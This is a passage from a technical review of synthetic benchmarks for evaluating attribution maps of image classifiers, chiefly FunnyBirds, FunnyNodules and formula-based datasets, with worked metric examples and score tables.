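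With only its beak and tail, the example bird could also be species Y. A well-trained network gives each of the two species a probability of about 50%, so it could predict either one. If it predicts Y, PC is 0. Without its beak and tail, the bird could also be species X, and if the network predicts X, DC is 1.

An explanation could do well on all three measures by marking everything, so Hesse and colleagues added distractibility (D). They remove each part and each background object in turn and call it unimportant if the output for the species falls by less than 5%. With *U* as the set of unimportant parts and objects,

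D = 1 − |*P* ∩ *U*| / |*U*|.

The example bird's output is 10, so the limit is a fall of 0.5, and the beak and eyes are unimportant. If there are also three unimportant background objects, *U* has five members. *P* includes one of them, the beak, so D = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. With 20 such objects instead of three, the same mistake would lower D only to 0.95. The beak raised the CSDC score because it belongs to a sufficient set, but it lowers D because this network hardly uses it.

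The 5% limit is somewhat arbitrary. The outputs here are logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Adding 20 to every species' logit wouldn't change any probability, but it would raise the limit from 0.5 to 1.5, and the feet would then count as unimportant too.

Hesse and colleagues calculate a completeness score by averaging D with the mean of the other three measures. For the example bird, the mean of CSDC, PC and DC is 0.56, so completeness is 0.68. An explanation that marked every part and background object would score about 1 on CSDC, PC and DC but 0 on D. One that marked nothing would score about 0 on the first three and 1 on D. Both would have a completeness of about 0.5, so 0.5 is a more useful baseline than 0.

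FunnyBirds also reports the network's accuracy and its background independence, which is the fraction of background objects whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%. If a network used the whole scene, a map that highlighted everything would be correct, and a low background independence would show that the network was doing this.

### Ranking the parts and comparing species

Single deletion (SD) uses the part importances instead of *P*. It compares their order with the order of the falls in output when the software removes one part at a time:

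SD = ½ + ½*ρ*, with *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of parts, *d* is the difference between a part's two ranks, and *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The example map ranks the parts tail, beak, wings, feet, eyes. Their order by fall in output is tail, wings, feet, beak, eyes. The beak is two places off and the wings and feet are each one place off, so the squared differences sum to 6. That gives *ρ* = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 and SD = 0.85. A random order has an average SD of 0.5.

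Ranks do not reflect the size of the differences. Swapping the tail and wings, whose removal lowers the output by 4.0 and 2.0, reduces the score by the same amount as swapping the beak and eyes, whose removal lowers the output by only 0.3 and 0.1. If a network hardly uses two or three of the parts, their order may be little more than noise, but it still counts fully towards the score.

Target sensitivity (TS) tests whether the explanation changes with the species it is supposed to explain. Hesse and colleagues choose two other species, *c*₁ and *c*₂, that each share exactly two parts with the bird, with no overlap. Suppose *c*₁ has the bird's beak and wings, and *c*₂ has its tail and eyes. They run the method on the same image once for each species. If *A* is the summed importance of the beak and wings, and *B* that of the tail and eyes, then

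TS = ½([*A*(*c*₁) > *A*(*c*₂)] + [*B*(*c*₂) > *B*(*c*₁)]).

Suppose *A* is 0.50 in the map for *c*₁ and 0.30 in the map for *c*₂, so the first comparison succeeds. If *B* is 0.35 for *c*₁ and 0.32 for *c*₂, the second comparison fails, and TS is 0.5.

This test uses only images on which removing the beak and wings lowers the network's output for *c*₁ more than removing the tail and eyes does, and the reverse holds for *c*₂. This makes it harder to excuse a bad score by saying that the network didn't associate those parts with those species.

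Target sensitivity, like the multiple questions in CLEVR-XAI, helps identify methods that only find conspicuous things. An edge filter produces the same map for both species, so neither comparison holds and it scores 0. Random maps score 0.5 on average. The overall FunnyBirds score is the mean of completeness, single deletion and target sensitivity.

### What a single removal measures

CSDC, like the earlier tests, compares explanations with the decision rule. The removal tests compare them with how the trained network's output changes, so they remain valid even if the network doesn't follow the rule as intended. Hesse and colleagues justify this by saying that an explanation should approximate the network's causal structure, and that one way to estimate that structure is to change the input and observe the output.

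Reducing that structure to five numbers requires a simplification. The FunnyBirds paper points out that the network is already the complete causal account, but is too complex for anyone to understand. For single deletion, the paper assumes a simple model that processes each part separately, and acknowledges that the real network may work differently. If the output were a sum of one contribution per part, removing the parts one at a time would recover each contribution exactly. But the birds have so many redundant parts that a network may well combine them in other ways.

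Suppose a network's output is 10 when a bird has its tail, its wings, or both, and 2 when it has neither. Both parts get an importance of 0, although removing them together lowers the output by 8. If the output is instead 2 whenever either part is missing, each removal lowers it by 8, and the two importances add up to 16, twice the effect of removing both.

These are the OR and AND rules from the discussion of SMERF. In general, the effects of removing each part alone add up to the effect of removing both plus the interaction, which is −8 for the OR rule and 8 for the AND rule.

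In practice, inputs are often only partly redundant. *TempShap* (2026) tested a forecasting model with two equally noisy copies of the same signal. Removing one input at a time captured only about half of the pair's joint value. This shortfall disappeared when the two inputs were only weakly correlated.

An importance of 0 can still be correct if the question is whether a feature is redundant once all the other information is available. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes this from how much the feature contributes to a prediction. Removing one part from an otherwise complete bird tests only for redundancy. In the OR example, Shapley values would give the tail and the wings 4 points each, which is a reasonable measure of their contributions. But single deletion would penalize a map for ranking them above a part whose removal lowers the output by 0.1.

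This kind of redundancy should be common in FunnyBirds. Of the 2,591 other possible combinations of parts, 21 differ from a given bird in exactly one part, so the expected number of such species among the other 49 is about 0.4. Around two thirds of species have none. For those species, a network that had learned the training task perfectly would still classify the bird with full confidence after any one part was removed, as long as the other four were visible.

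All five parts would then look unimportant if importance were measured by probability. Hesse and colleagues instead measure the logit, which can fall while the probability stays close to 100%. Single deletion can therefore rank the parts by how much the logit falls, but some of the differences between them may have no effect on the network's decision.

Redundancy also creates a conflict between the deletion check and distractibility. In the OR example, an explanation that marks only the tail fails the deletion check, because the wings alone preserve the prediction. An explanation that marks both parts passes, but it scores lower on distractibility, because removing either part alone doesn't lower the output. No choice of parts gets a perfect score on deletion, distractibility and preservation together.

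A network can also benefit from using more parts than it strictly needs. Ngo and colleagues prove that a smallest sufficient set has no tolerance for error. Each part is the only one in the set that rules out some other species, so misreading a single part can lead to the wrong answer. A network that also uses the feet and beak has some protection against misreading the wings. An explanation that includes the feet and beak may describe that network accurately, even if each makes little difference on its own.

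FunnyBirds could measure these combined effects. Five parts give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so rendering all of them for the 500 test birds would take 16,000 images. The training set already includes birds with any number of parts missing. Researchers could then calculate exact Shapley values and the interaction between any two parts. Hesse and colleagues consider only individual parts because most explanation methods give each feature its own score. That is a good reason not to grade methods on interactions, but Shapley values also give one score per part, so the same attribution maps could be compared with them.

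## What FunnyBirds showed about explanation methods

In 2023, Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of network and explanation method on FunnyBirds. Twenty applied a general method to one of three standard networks: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16. The other four used networks designed to be easier to explain.

### The 2023 scores

Hesse and colleagues call the single deletion score "correctness" and the target sensitivity score "contrastivity". An uninformative explanation scores about 0.5 on correctness, contrastivity and completeness, so an overall mean of 0.5 is close to the bottom of the useful range.

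The first number in each cell below is this mean. The second, derived from the correctness score, is the average rank correlation between the explanation's ranking of the parts and their ranking by how much the output falls when each is removed.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85, 0.34 | 0.81, 0.18 | 0.82, 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.83, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.06 | 0.76, 0.26 |
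| Grad-CAM | 0.86, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.78, 0.46 | 0.62, 0.12 | 0.77, 0.58 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.69, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.08 | 0.57, 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.30, undefined | 0.29, undefined | 0.30, undefined |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.52, 0.52 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.86, 0.48 |

The last two methods apply only to transformers. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one map, and Chefer LRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

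BagNet, one of the four special networks, had the best mean of all 24 combinations, 0.90. It processes patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the evidence from each, so a map of those contributions comes close to a full description of how it works. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this is why it did so well. But its rank correlation was 0.52. One likely reason is that the effect of removing a part also depends on what appears in its place, usually the body or the background, while the map shows only the part's own contribution.

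The B-cos network, which encourages each layer's weights to align with its input, had a mean of 0.82. X-DNN, a ResNet-50 without bias terms, had 0.79. ProtoPNet was reported to have a mean of 0.48, but that figure later turned out to be wrong.

The ranking of the general methods depends on the backbone. Grad-CAM had the best mean on VGG16, the third best on ResNet-50 and the fifth best on the transformer. Some of the drop from VGG16 to ResNet-50 may come from resolution, because Grad-CAM's grid is usually twice as fine in each direction on VGG16. On the transformer, Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.48, so its maps didn't reliably shift towards the right parts when the target species changed.

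Integrated Gradients was the most consistent of the general methods. Taking the absolute values of its scores raised completeness by 0.01 to 0.04 but lowered contrastivity by 0.08 to 0.17. Hesse and colleagues think the negative scores help identify regions that don't belong to the species.

### What a correctness score of 0.59 means

Integrated Gradients had a correctness score of 0.59 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. The score is ½ + ½*ρ*, so a correlation of zero gives 0.5. With five parts, the squared differences in rank add up to 20 on average for a random order. They added up to about 16.4 for Integrated Gradients and about 8.4 for RISE on ViT-B/16, which had the highest correctness score in 2023.

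Hesse and colleagues describe correctness as a weakness of every method they examined. They suggest this may be because the methods cannot rank the parts reliably, or because a map with one score per place is too simple a description of the network.

In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) reran RISE with the official FunnyBirds settings and reproduced the published correctness scores to within 0.005 on all three backbones. The rerun gave raw correlations of 0.12, 0.45 and 0.58, so the low values aren't caused by one group's software.

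Another result from the same rerun may help explain why ResNet-50 is so difficult. Lei You also ranked the parts by the absolute size of the change in output when each one was missing. This ranking is almost the answer key itself, and it correlated with the key at 1.00 on VGG16 and 0.98 on ViT-B/16, but at only 0.76 on ResNet-50. Most likely, removing a part sometimes raises ResNet-50's output for the species, and taking the absolute size counts that rise as importance. A map without negative scores would have the same problem. This explanation fits the results for Integrated Gradients, where taking absolute values reduced the correlation from 0.18 to 0.06 on ResNet-50 but raised it slightly on VGG16.

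### Means that include undefined scores

LIME's published mean of about 0.30 is not a useful measure of its performance, because it counts LIME's undefined correctness and contrastivity scores as zero and is therefore just its completeness score divided by three. On completeness alone, LIME scored 0.91, 0.86 and 0.90 on the three backbones, compared with 0.95, 0.86 and 0.88 for Integrated Gradients.

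Attention rollout also has a zero in its mean, for contrastivity, because it can't produce a separate map for each species. This zero is easier to defend, because target sensitivity tests exactly that ability. Rollout's other two scores average 0.79, so it may still be useful to someone who only wants to know which parts the network uses overall.

### How much the scores vary

Hesse and colleagues trained each network twice and kept the more accurate one. To check stability, they compared the two runs for Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient. On the convolutional networks, the mean differed by at most 0.023, and usually by less than 0.01. On the transformer, it differed by 0.035 for Integrated Gradients and 0.039 for Input × Gradient.

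Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. These include Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients on VGG16 and the B-cos network's lead over Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. Grad-CAM's drop of 0.17 from VGG16 to ResNet-50 is much too large to dismiss this way.

The individual measures are less stable than the mean. On the transformer, the preservation and deletion checks changed by 0.10 to 0.13 between runs. These checks give a yes-or-no result for each image, so a small change in the network can reverse many results.

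Hesse and colleagues also compared the 500 test images with a set of 2,500, on which RISE would take about 50 hours using one A100 graphics processor. The mean changed by less than 0.01, and they concluded that 500 images are enough. But the preservation score for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 changed by 0.079. The sampling error is only about 0.01 for a score of 0.94 on 500 images, so something else probably changed too, perhaps the automatically chosen threshold for calling a part important. Small differences in a single completeness measure therefore deserve little weight.

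### Prototypes and swaps that don't match

Besides the general scores, Hesse and colleagues carried out two studies of coherence, meaning whether an explanation makes sense to a person.

One analysis in FunnyBirds checked whether the patches that ProtoPNet picks out in a test image show the same parts as the prototypes it pairs them with. An explanation that pairs a beak with a wing is unlikely to help anyone. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 shared a part with their prototype. No bird part appeared in 26.3% of the patches, and 18.5% contained four or five.

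The large patches inflate the result, because a patch containing nearly the whole bird will match almost any prototype that shows a part. If all 185 large patches matched, then only 325 of the other 552 patches that touched a part did, or 59%.

In the second study, Hesse and colleagues examined counterfactual visual explanations. This method takes images of two species and swaps cells of the network's internal grid between them. It chooses the swaps that most change the prediction from one species to the other, then highlights their locations. Using VGG16 and four kinds of image pair, they counted how many swaps were between cells with no part in common, such as an eye exchanged for a neck.

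| Difference between the birds | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 1.65 mismatched swaps | 1.30 |
| Several parts (about four on average) | 2.75 | 2.62 |

One well-chosen swap should often be enough when the birds differ in a single part, so an average of 1.65 mismatched swaps is a poor result. The higher numbers in the second row are harder to interpret because they are counts rather than rates, and birds that differ in more ways probably need more swaps.

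Both studies show that people would have trouble using these explanations, but not that the explanations are wrong about the network. The method selects swaps because they change the network's output, so a swap between an eye and a neck may accurately reflect something strange in the network. A ProtoPNet may likewise treat a beak and a wing as similar.

### The dispute over ProtoPNet's score

In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) argued that the FunnyBirds evaluation was unfair to ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet computes a similarity map for each prototype, with a value for every location in the image. FunnyBirds reduced each map to a box and filled the box with the map's highest value. In one example, the box covered almost the entire bird, so the eyes got an importance of 333 although their value in the similarity map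 was 0.

Their alternative multiplies each similarity map by its prototype's weight for the species and adds the maps together. FunnyBirds can then handle the result like any other attribution map.

Hesse and colleagues hadn't yet released all their code, so Opłatek and colleagues wrote their own version and trained their own networks. Correctness rose from the published 0.24 to 0.73, which they attributed to the similarity maps. When the original code came out, they found a serious error in it. Fixing the error raised correctness to 0.75 even with the boxes. They reported this in an erratum, along with new scores for both conversions on the original network.

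| Measure | Boxes, published | Boxes, corrected | Similarity maps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Overall mean | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The error therefore accounts for most of ProtoPNet's bad result, and the boxes for a smaller part. The published correctness score was itself a warning sign, because it corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, while an explanation unrelated to the network would average about zero. The order of the parts was closer to reversed than to random, which is hard to explain without a mistake in the calculation.

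With similarity maps, ProtoPNet scores 0.83 on correctness, higher than any score in the 2023 table. Its contrastivity is still low, and so is its distractibility, which means that its explanations include many parts the network hardly uses. Hesse and colleagues had concluded that ProtoPNet was poor at both correctness and contrastivity, but these results support only the conclusion about contrastivity.

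The last two columns describe the same network and the same prototypes, so the differences between them come only from the conversion. The conversion changes the overall mean by 0.05, more than retraining did in the stability checks. Boxes tend to cover too many parts, which improves the scores on the first three measures but worsens the score on distractibility.

Opłatek and colleagues recommend similarity maps for future tests. Higher scores can't justify that choice, because researchers could then pick whichever conversion gives their method the highest score. Their better argument is that the network computes the similarity maps, while the boxes are only an approximation drawn afterwards. But people who use ProtoPNet usually see the boxes, so a score for the boxes is more informative about the explanation they get.

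Work on photographs suggests that neither conversion is ideal. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested ProtoPNet and a related network on images of birds and cars. They found that the standard visualisations picked out the wrong regions, and that SmoothGrad and a relative of LRP produced more faithful patches. The similarity maps probably have the same problem as the boxes, because both are made by enlarging the same coarse grid.

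Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) go further in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* and argue that these networks localise to the entire image instead of to parts. If they are right, a patch of empty background could match a prototype because of information from the bird next to it, which would explain some of the 26.3% of patches that touched no part.

ProtoPNet's results also depend on the backbone, so one trained network is not enough to judge the method. In Opłatek and colleagues' own version of the test, correctness was 0.73 with ResNet-50 but only 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet169, which is no better than a random order. Contrastivity, however, was higher with VGG19 (0.80) than with ResNet-50 (0.50). Their ResNet-50 networks averaged 0.40 on preservation with similarity maps, compared with 0.84 for the network that Hesse and colleagues released.

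Other researchers have continued to use the wrong numbers. *SIC* (2025), which introduces a network that classifies images by their similarity to stored examples, lists ProtoPNet with the uncorrected scores of 0.24 and 0.46. The ProtoPNet baseline matters because FunnyBirds is still a common test for prototype networks, as in *ProtoQuant* (2026).

### Newer methods

The best recent results for standard networks come from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows the same series of blended images as Integrated Gradients. At each step it divides the change in the network's output among the pixels, and pixel *i* gets the share

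*w*ᵢ = exp(*g*ᵢ²/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*g*ⱼ²/*τ*),

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient at that pixel and *τ* is a constant. When *τ* is large, the shares are almost equal unless a pixel has an unusually large gradient, so small random variations in the gradients have little effect on the map.

The table compares ERIG and other newer methods with the best general method of 2023 on each backbone. It also includes BagNet, the best overall.

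| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients (2023) | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | ConEx (2026) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | ERIG (2026) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM (2023) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | ERIG (2026) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP (2023) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
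| ViT-B/16 | ERIG (2026) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| SIC with ResNet-50 | Built in (2025) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| BagNet | Built in (2023) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

ERIG's lead is small. On ViT-B/16 it is about 0.02, less than the change retraining the network can produce. Myana and colleagues compared ERIG on FunnyBirds only with SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and three variants of Integrated Gradients, leaving out ERIG's closest rivals, Grad-CAM and Chefer LRP. Their figures for Integrated Gradients match the 2023 values to two decimal places, so they probably copied them.

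Of the six methods in these experiments, ERIG was the best on all three backbones at covering a sufficient part set and at avoiding parts that the network doesn't use, but it didn't have the highest correctness on any backbone. Its correctness scores correspond to rank correlations of 0.22 on ResNet-50, 0.40 on VGG16 and 0.53 on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad, a much older method, had higher correctness than ERIG on VGG16 and ViT-B/16 in the same experiments, and RISE had already reached 0.79 on ViT-B/16 in 2023.

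ConEx has a lower mean score on FunnyBirds than Integrated Gradients had three years earlier, although Elisha and colleagues describe ConEx as state of the art. They compared it only with the five methods that had done best in their tests on photographs, which didn't include Integrated Gradients. ConEx has the highest correctness score in the table for an ordinary ResNet-50, but Elisha and colleagues gave it the five bird parts as its named features, which is an advantage in a test that scores parts.

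Their results for older methods also differ from the original ones. Grad-CAM's contrastivity on ResNet-50 was 0.68 in their experiments and 0.78 in 2023, although they used the network Hesse and colleagues had released. Software details may therefore affect scores as much as some of the improvements new papers report.

A method that can remove the parts itself can achieve much higher correctness. Lei You's DECAF starts from an uninformative image and gradually reveals two versions of the scene, one with the part and one without it. It scores the part by how closely the difference in output along the way agrees with the final difference. With nine steps, the rank correlations were 0.62 on ResNet-50, 0.90 on VGG16 and 0.85 on ViT-B/16. But these runs used the same rendered removals that define the correct order, so DECAF had access to the answers. Lei You presents the runs only as a check.

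For the main comparison, Lei You tested the methods against two other ways of removing a part, filling the gap from the surrounding pixels and covering it with background texture. The average correlations over the three networks were 0.41 for DECAF, 0.30 for RISE, 0.27 for Integrated Gradients and 0.02 for Input × Gradient. RISE, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient came in the same order in 2023, when their averages were 0.39, 0.27 and 0.07. This is some evidence that their order doesn't depend on re-rendering the birds.

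For SmoothGrad, however, the average correlation was −0.05 in this test but about 0.36 according to the correctness scores of Myana and colleagues. The two studies removed parts differently and may have used different settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### FunnyBirds as a standard for other measures

Domeniconi and colleagues used the FunnyBirds score as a standard for judging evaluation metrics, as they had done with the masks in their *Where's Waldo?* images. Average Drop again correlated least with the standard. But ARCC, the best metric on the Waldo images, was no longer clearly better than ROAD, its component that compares the effects of altering the most and least important pixels.

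ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, and FunnyBirds also relies mainly on orders and thresholds. Cosine similarity, the standard for the Waldo images, depends on the exact values in the map, as does ARCC. The choice of standard therefore partly determines which metric wins.

Domeniconi and colleagues also object that FunnyBirds and similar tests focus on whole parts and neglect fine detail. FunnyBirds adds up the attribution within each part, so a map that highlights only the tip of the beak can get the same score as one that covers the whole beak. That is enough to find out whether a network uses the beak, but a dermatologist checking whether a network relies on the irregular edge of a mole would need a more precise test.

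## Labels computed from measured attributes or formulas

Some designers make the label depend on how round, bent, sharp or numerous things are, because some features can't simply be removed. Software can remove a beak from a rendered bird, but it can only make a mole's irregular edge smoother or rougher. Such rules are closer to how a doctor reads a scan, but they are hard to explain with attribution maps, which show where the evidence is but not which property of that place mattered.

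### What a location leaves out

In CLEVR-XAI, the questions "What colour is the small sphere?" and "What material is the small sphere?" have the same mask, so one attribution map can receive a full score for both, even though they ask about different attributes. Detail within the object helps a little to tell attributes apart, since a network can determine colour from any patch of the surface but needs the outline to determine shape. But the outline also carries information about size, edge sharpness and contrast with the background.

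Attribution share can be the same for networks that compute different labels, because it depends only on proportions. Suppose an image contains three circles. One network outputs the number of circles, and another outputs 1 if there is at least one. Shapley values give each circle a score of 1 for the first network and ⅓ for the second, but each circle's share is a third in both cases.

In the extreme case, a rule depends on the whole arrangement of objects. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) uses square images of simple coloured shapes and defines a pattern as the set of all images for which some statement is true. In its main example, each image has four objects in two pairs. The objects in each pair have the same shape, but only one pair has matching colours. All four objects matter, so an attribution map that highlights all four is correct, but it would be equally correct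 for many other rules.

Müller and Holzinger instead want the explanation to be a statement, which they test with counterexamples. For example, "two pairs of objects with the same shape" is too general because it allows both pairs to match in colour, while "two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is too specific because it excludes squares.

### FunnyNodules

Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *FunnyNodules*, adapted the idea of FunnyBirds to medical images. Gallée and colleagues presented the final version at a medical imaging conference in July 2026. Their program draws grey ellipses that loosely resemble lung nodules, small growths that radiologists rate for how likely they are to be cancer. It controls six attributes:

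- roundness, from 1 (round) to 5 (oval)
- spiculation, meaning spikes around the edge, from 1 (none) to 5 (marked)
- edge sharpness, from 1 (sharp) to 5 (soft)
- size, from 1 (small) to 5 (big)
- intensity, from 1 (dark) to 5 (bright)
- internal structure, a small textured area that is either absent (0) or present (1)

The program also varies the rotation and the background noise at random. A rule turns the attributes into a class from 1 to 5. Spiculation, edge sharpness, size and intensity have fairly simple effects, but the effect of roundness depends on whether the nodule has the internal structure. Without the structure, an oval shape (4 or 5) adds 2 to the score that determines the class, and a round one (1 or 2) subtracts 2. With the structure, the signs are reversed. If half of the nodules have the structure, roundness alone therefore gives no information about the class, much as a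 single shape gives none under an XOR rule.

Gallée and colleagues trained five models. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 predict the class and the attributes side by side. In HierViT, Proto-Caps and a concept bottleneck model, the class prediction builds on the attributes.

To test whether a model gives the right answer for the right reasons, the researchers changed one attribute and kept everything else fixed, including the random seed. They drew 100 images for each variation and compared the average predicted class with the class given by the rule. The models followed the rule for most attributes, but not for roundness. When the researchers set the other attributes to 3 and varied roundness with and without the internal structure, they found that all the models had learned the relation between roundness and class correctly only for nodules without the structure.

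Accuracy would barely show this. The next table gives each model's accuracy on the class, then its average accuracy on the six attributes, calculated from figures published by Gallée and colleagues. A prediction on a five-point scale counts as correct if it is at most one point off.

| Model | 100 training images | 500 | 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.83, 0.87 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
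| DenseNet-121 | 0.82, 0.88 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| HierViT | 0.85, 0.92 | 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Proto-Caps | 0.74, 0.78 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.48, 0.87 | 0.50, 0.86 | 0.95, 0.99 |

The measure is lenient. If all five classes were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.60.

With 500 images, the concept bottleneck model could read the attributes fairly well but hadn't learned how they determine the class. DenseNet-121 had the opposite problem, with a perfect score on the class and a lower one on the attributes. Gallée and colleagues regard that as a reason for distrust, and they summarise the comparison in a Trust Index:

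TI = *P* − *A*/*P*,

where *P* is the accuracy on the class and *A* the average accuracy on the attributes. A value near 0 is supposed to be good, a clearly positive value means that the model predicts the class without having learned the attributes well, and a clearly negative value means that it hasn't learned the rule.

The formula doesn't quite do this. If both accuracies are 0.8, the index is −0.2, and it reaches 0 only if the accuracy on the attributes drops to 0.64 and the other stays at 0.8. ResNet-50 has an index of −0.225 with 100 images, although its two accuracies differ by only 0.04. The plain difference *P* − *A* would be easier to interpret.

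Predicting the attributes accurately does not show that a model uses them to predict the class. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 could predict roundness correctly in one output and ignore it in the class prediction. Changing one attribute at a time is a better test because it measures how the class prediction responds.

HierViT and Proto-Caps also explain their predictions with prototypes. For each attribute, they show a training image whose value is closest to the detected value. Gallée and colleagues checked whether these images had the right values. The scores ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 for HierViT, which was weakest on edge sharpness, and from 0.86 to 0.995 for Proto-Caps, which was weakest on size. The prototypes were therefore mostly good examples of the attributes, but these scores don't measure how much each attribute counted towards the class.

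FunnyNodules also provides a mask for each attribute, so researchers can score a map of what a model used to predict that attribute. The mask for spiculation covers the spikes, the mask for edge sharpness is a ring that is narrow for sharp edges and wide for soft ones, and the mask for internal structure covers the textured area. For size and intensity, Gallée and colleagues hypothesise that the whole nodule matters. Like the whole-part masks in an8Flower, this is a guess, since a network could judge size from the outline alone.

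### Formulas over counted shapes

Most of the masks described so far treat each region as either relevant or irrelevant. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, wanted to know how relevant each region should be, so they computed the label from a formula:

*F*(image) = Σ *w*ᵢ *g*ᵢ(image),

where *g*ᵢ measures something about pattern *i*, such as how often it occurs, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The weights serve as the answer key.

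In the main dataset, AIXI-Shape, the patterns are white circles, squares and crosses on a black background. Each image has at most two of each, with random sizes and positions and no overlaps. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. The weights are 0.55 for circles, 0.27 for squares and 0.18 for crosses.

Take an image with two circles and one square. Dividing each count by two, so that it runs from 0 to 1, gives

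*F* = 0.55 × 1 + 0.27 × ½ + 0.18 × 0 = 0.685.

Removing either circle lowers the output by 0.275, and removing the square lowers it by 0.135. The three drops add up to the whole output, 0.685, and a circle counts about twice as much as the square, consistent with the weights. A map that scored the circles and the square equally would pass an ordinary mask test but would be wrong here.

The second formula replaces each scaled count *g* with sin(π*g*/2). One circle now contributes 0.389 and two together contribute 0.55, so the second circle adds much less than the first.

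| Object | Weight in the key | Fall when removed, linear formula | Fall when removed, sine formula | Shapley value, sine formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each circle | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.161 | 0.275 |
| The square | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.191 | 0.191 |

Under the sine formula, removing the square changes the output more than removing either circle, although each circle has twice the square's weight. Shapley values rank the circles first again. The correct attribution therefore depends on how "contribution" is defined, even when the formula is known exactly.

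The key also uses the same weights for every image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list this as a limitation of the formula approach in their 2026 framework, because the weights describe importance in general rather than in a particular image. They replaced formulas with removals like those in FunnyBirds and extended these to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine methods, all of which work without access to the model's internals, and reported significant limitations.

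### Whether a trained network inherits the weights

The 2023 paper argues that a network which estimates the formula correctly must also have learned the weights. This is nearly right for whole shapes and the linear formula. Painting a shape black in AIXI-Shape produces another image of the kind the network was trained on, so if the network's outputs are correct for the original and the painted image, their difference is correct too. Small errors can still distort the measured effect of less important shapes. Removing a cross changes the output by only 0.09, so an error of 0.05 in the network's output is more than half of that change.

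The argument doesn't extend to pixels, because a network can recognise a square from one corner. It also fails for the paper's classification task, where the label is 1 if

1 × *g*₁ − 0.5 × *g*₂ ≥ 0.

With at most two of each pattern, the label is 0 only if the second pattern is present and the first is absent, although the paper describes the rule as a test of whether there are more of the first pattern than the second. Replacing 0.5 with 0.3 or 0.1 wouldn't change any label, so no network could learn the value 0.5 from the labels.

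Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked their answer key against LIME, which they modified to try every combination of hidden shapes instead of a random sample. They measured the earth mover's distance between LIME's maps and the key, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.04 to 0.09 when LIME explained the formula itself and 0.07 to 0.09 when it explained a trained network. When LIME used the smallest number of samples, the distance was 0.29 to 0.87.

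This is decent evidence that the networks respond to missing shapes much as the formula does. But because LIME hid whole shapes, the check can't show which pixels of a shape a network uses. The check also uses an attribution method to validate a key meant for judging attribution methods.

### Later comparisons with textured backgrounds

A few months later, LIME did badly on the same team's own test. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, put the same shapes on three kinds of background and compared 13 methods with their default settings. Each cell below gives the earth mover's distance, where lower is better, then the overlap. To compute the overlap, they rescale the map and the key to sum to 1 each, then add up the smaller of the two values at every pixel, so a perfect map scores 1.

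| Method | Identical stripes | One wood texture | 5,640 textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.035, 0.060 | 0.032, 0.068 | 0.019, 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053, 0.099 | 0.032, 0.094 | 0.022, 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064, 0.077 | 0.045, 0.073 | 0.030, 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.074, 0.061 | 0.056, 0.047 | 0.030, 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225, 0.084 | 0.313, 0.029 | 0.256, 0.038 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270, 0.027 | 0.322, 0.020 | 0.249, 0.025 |
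| LIME | 0.460, 0.025 | 0.387, 0.010 | 0.394, 0.015 |
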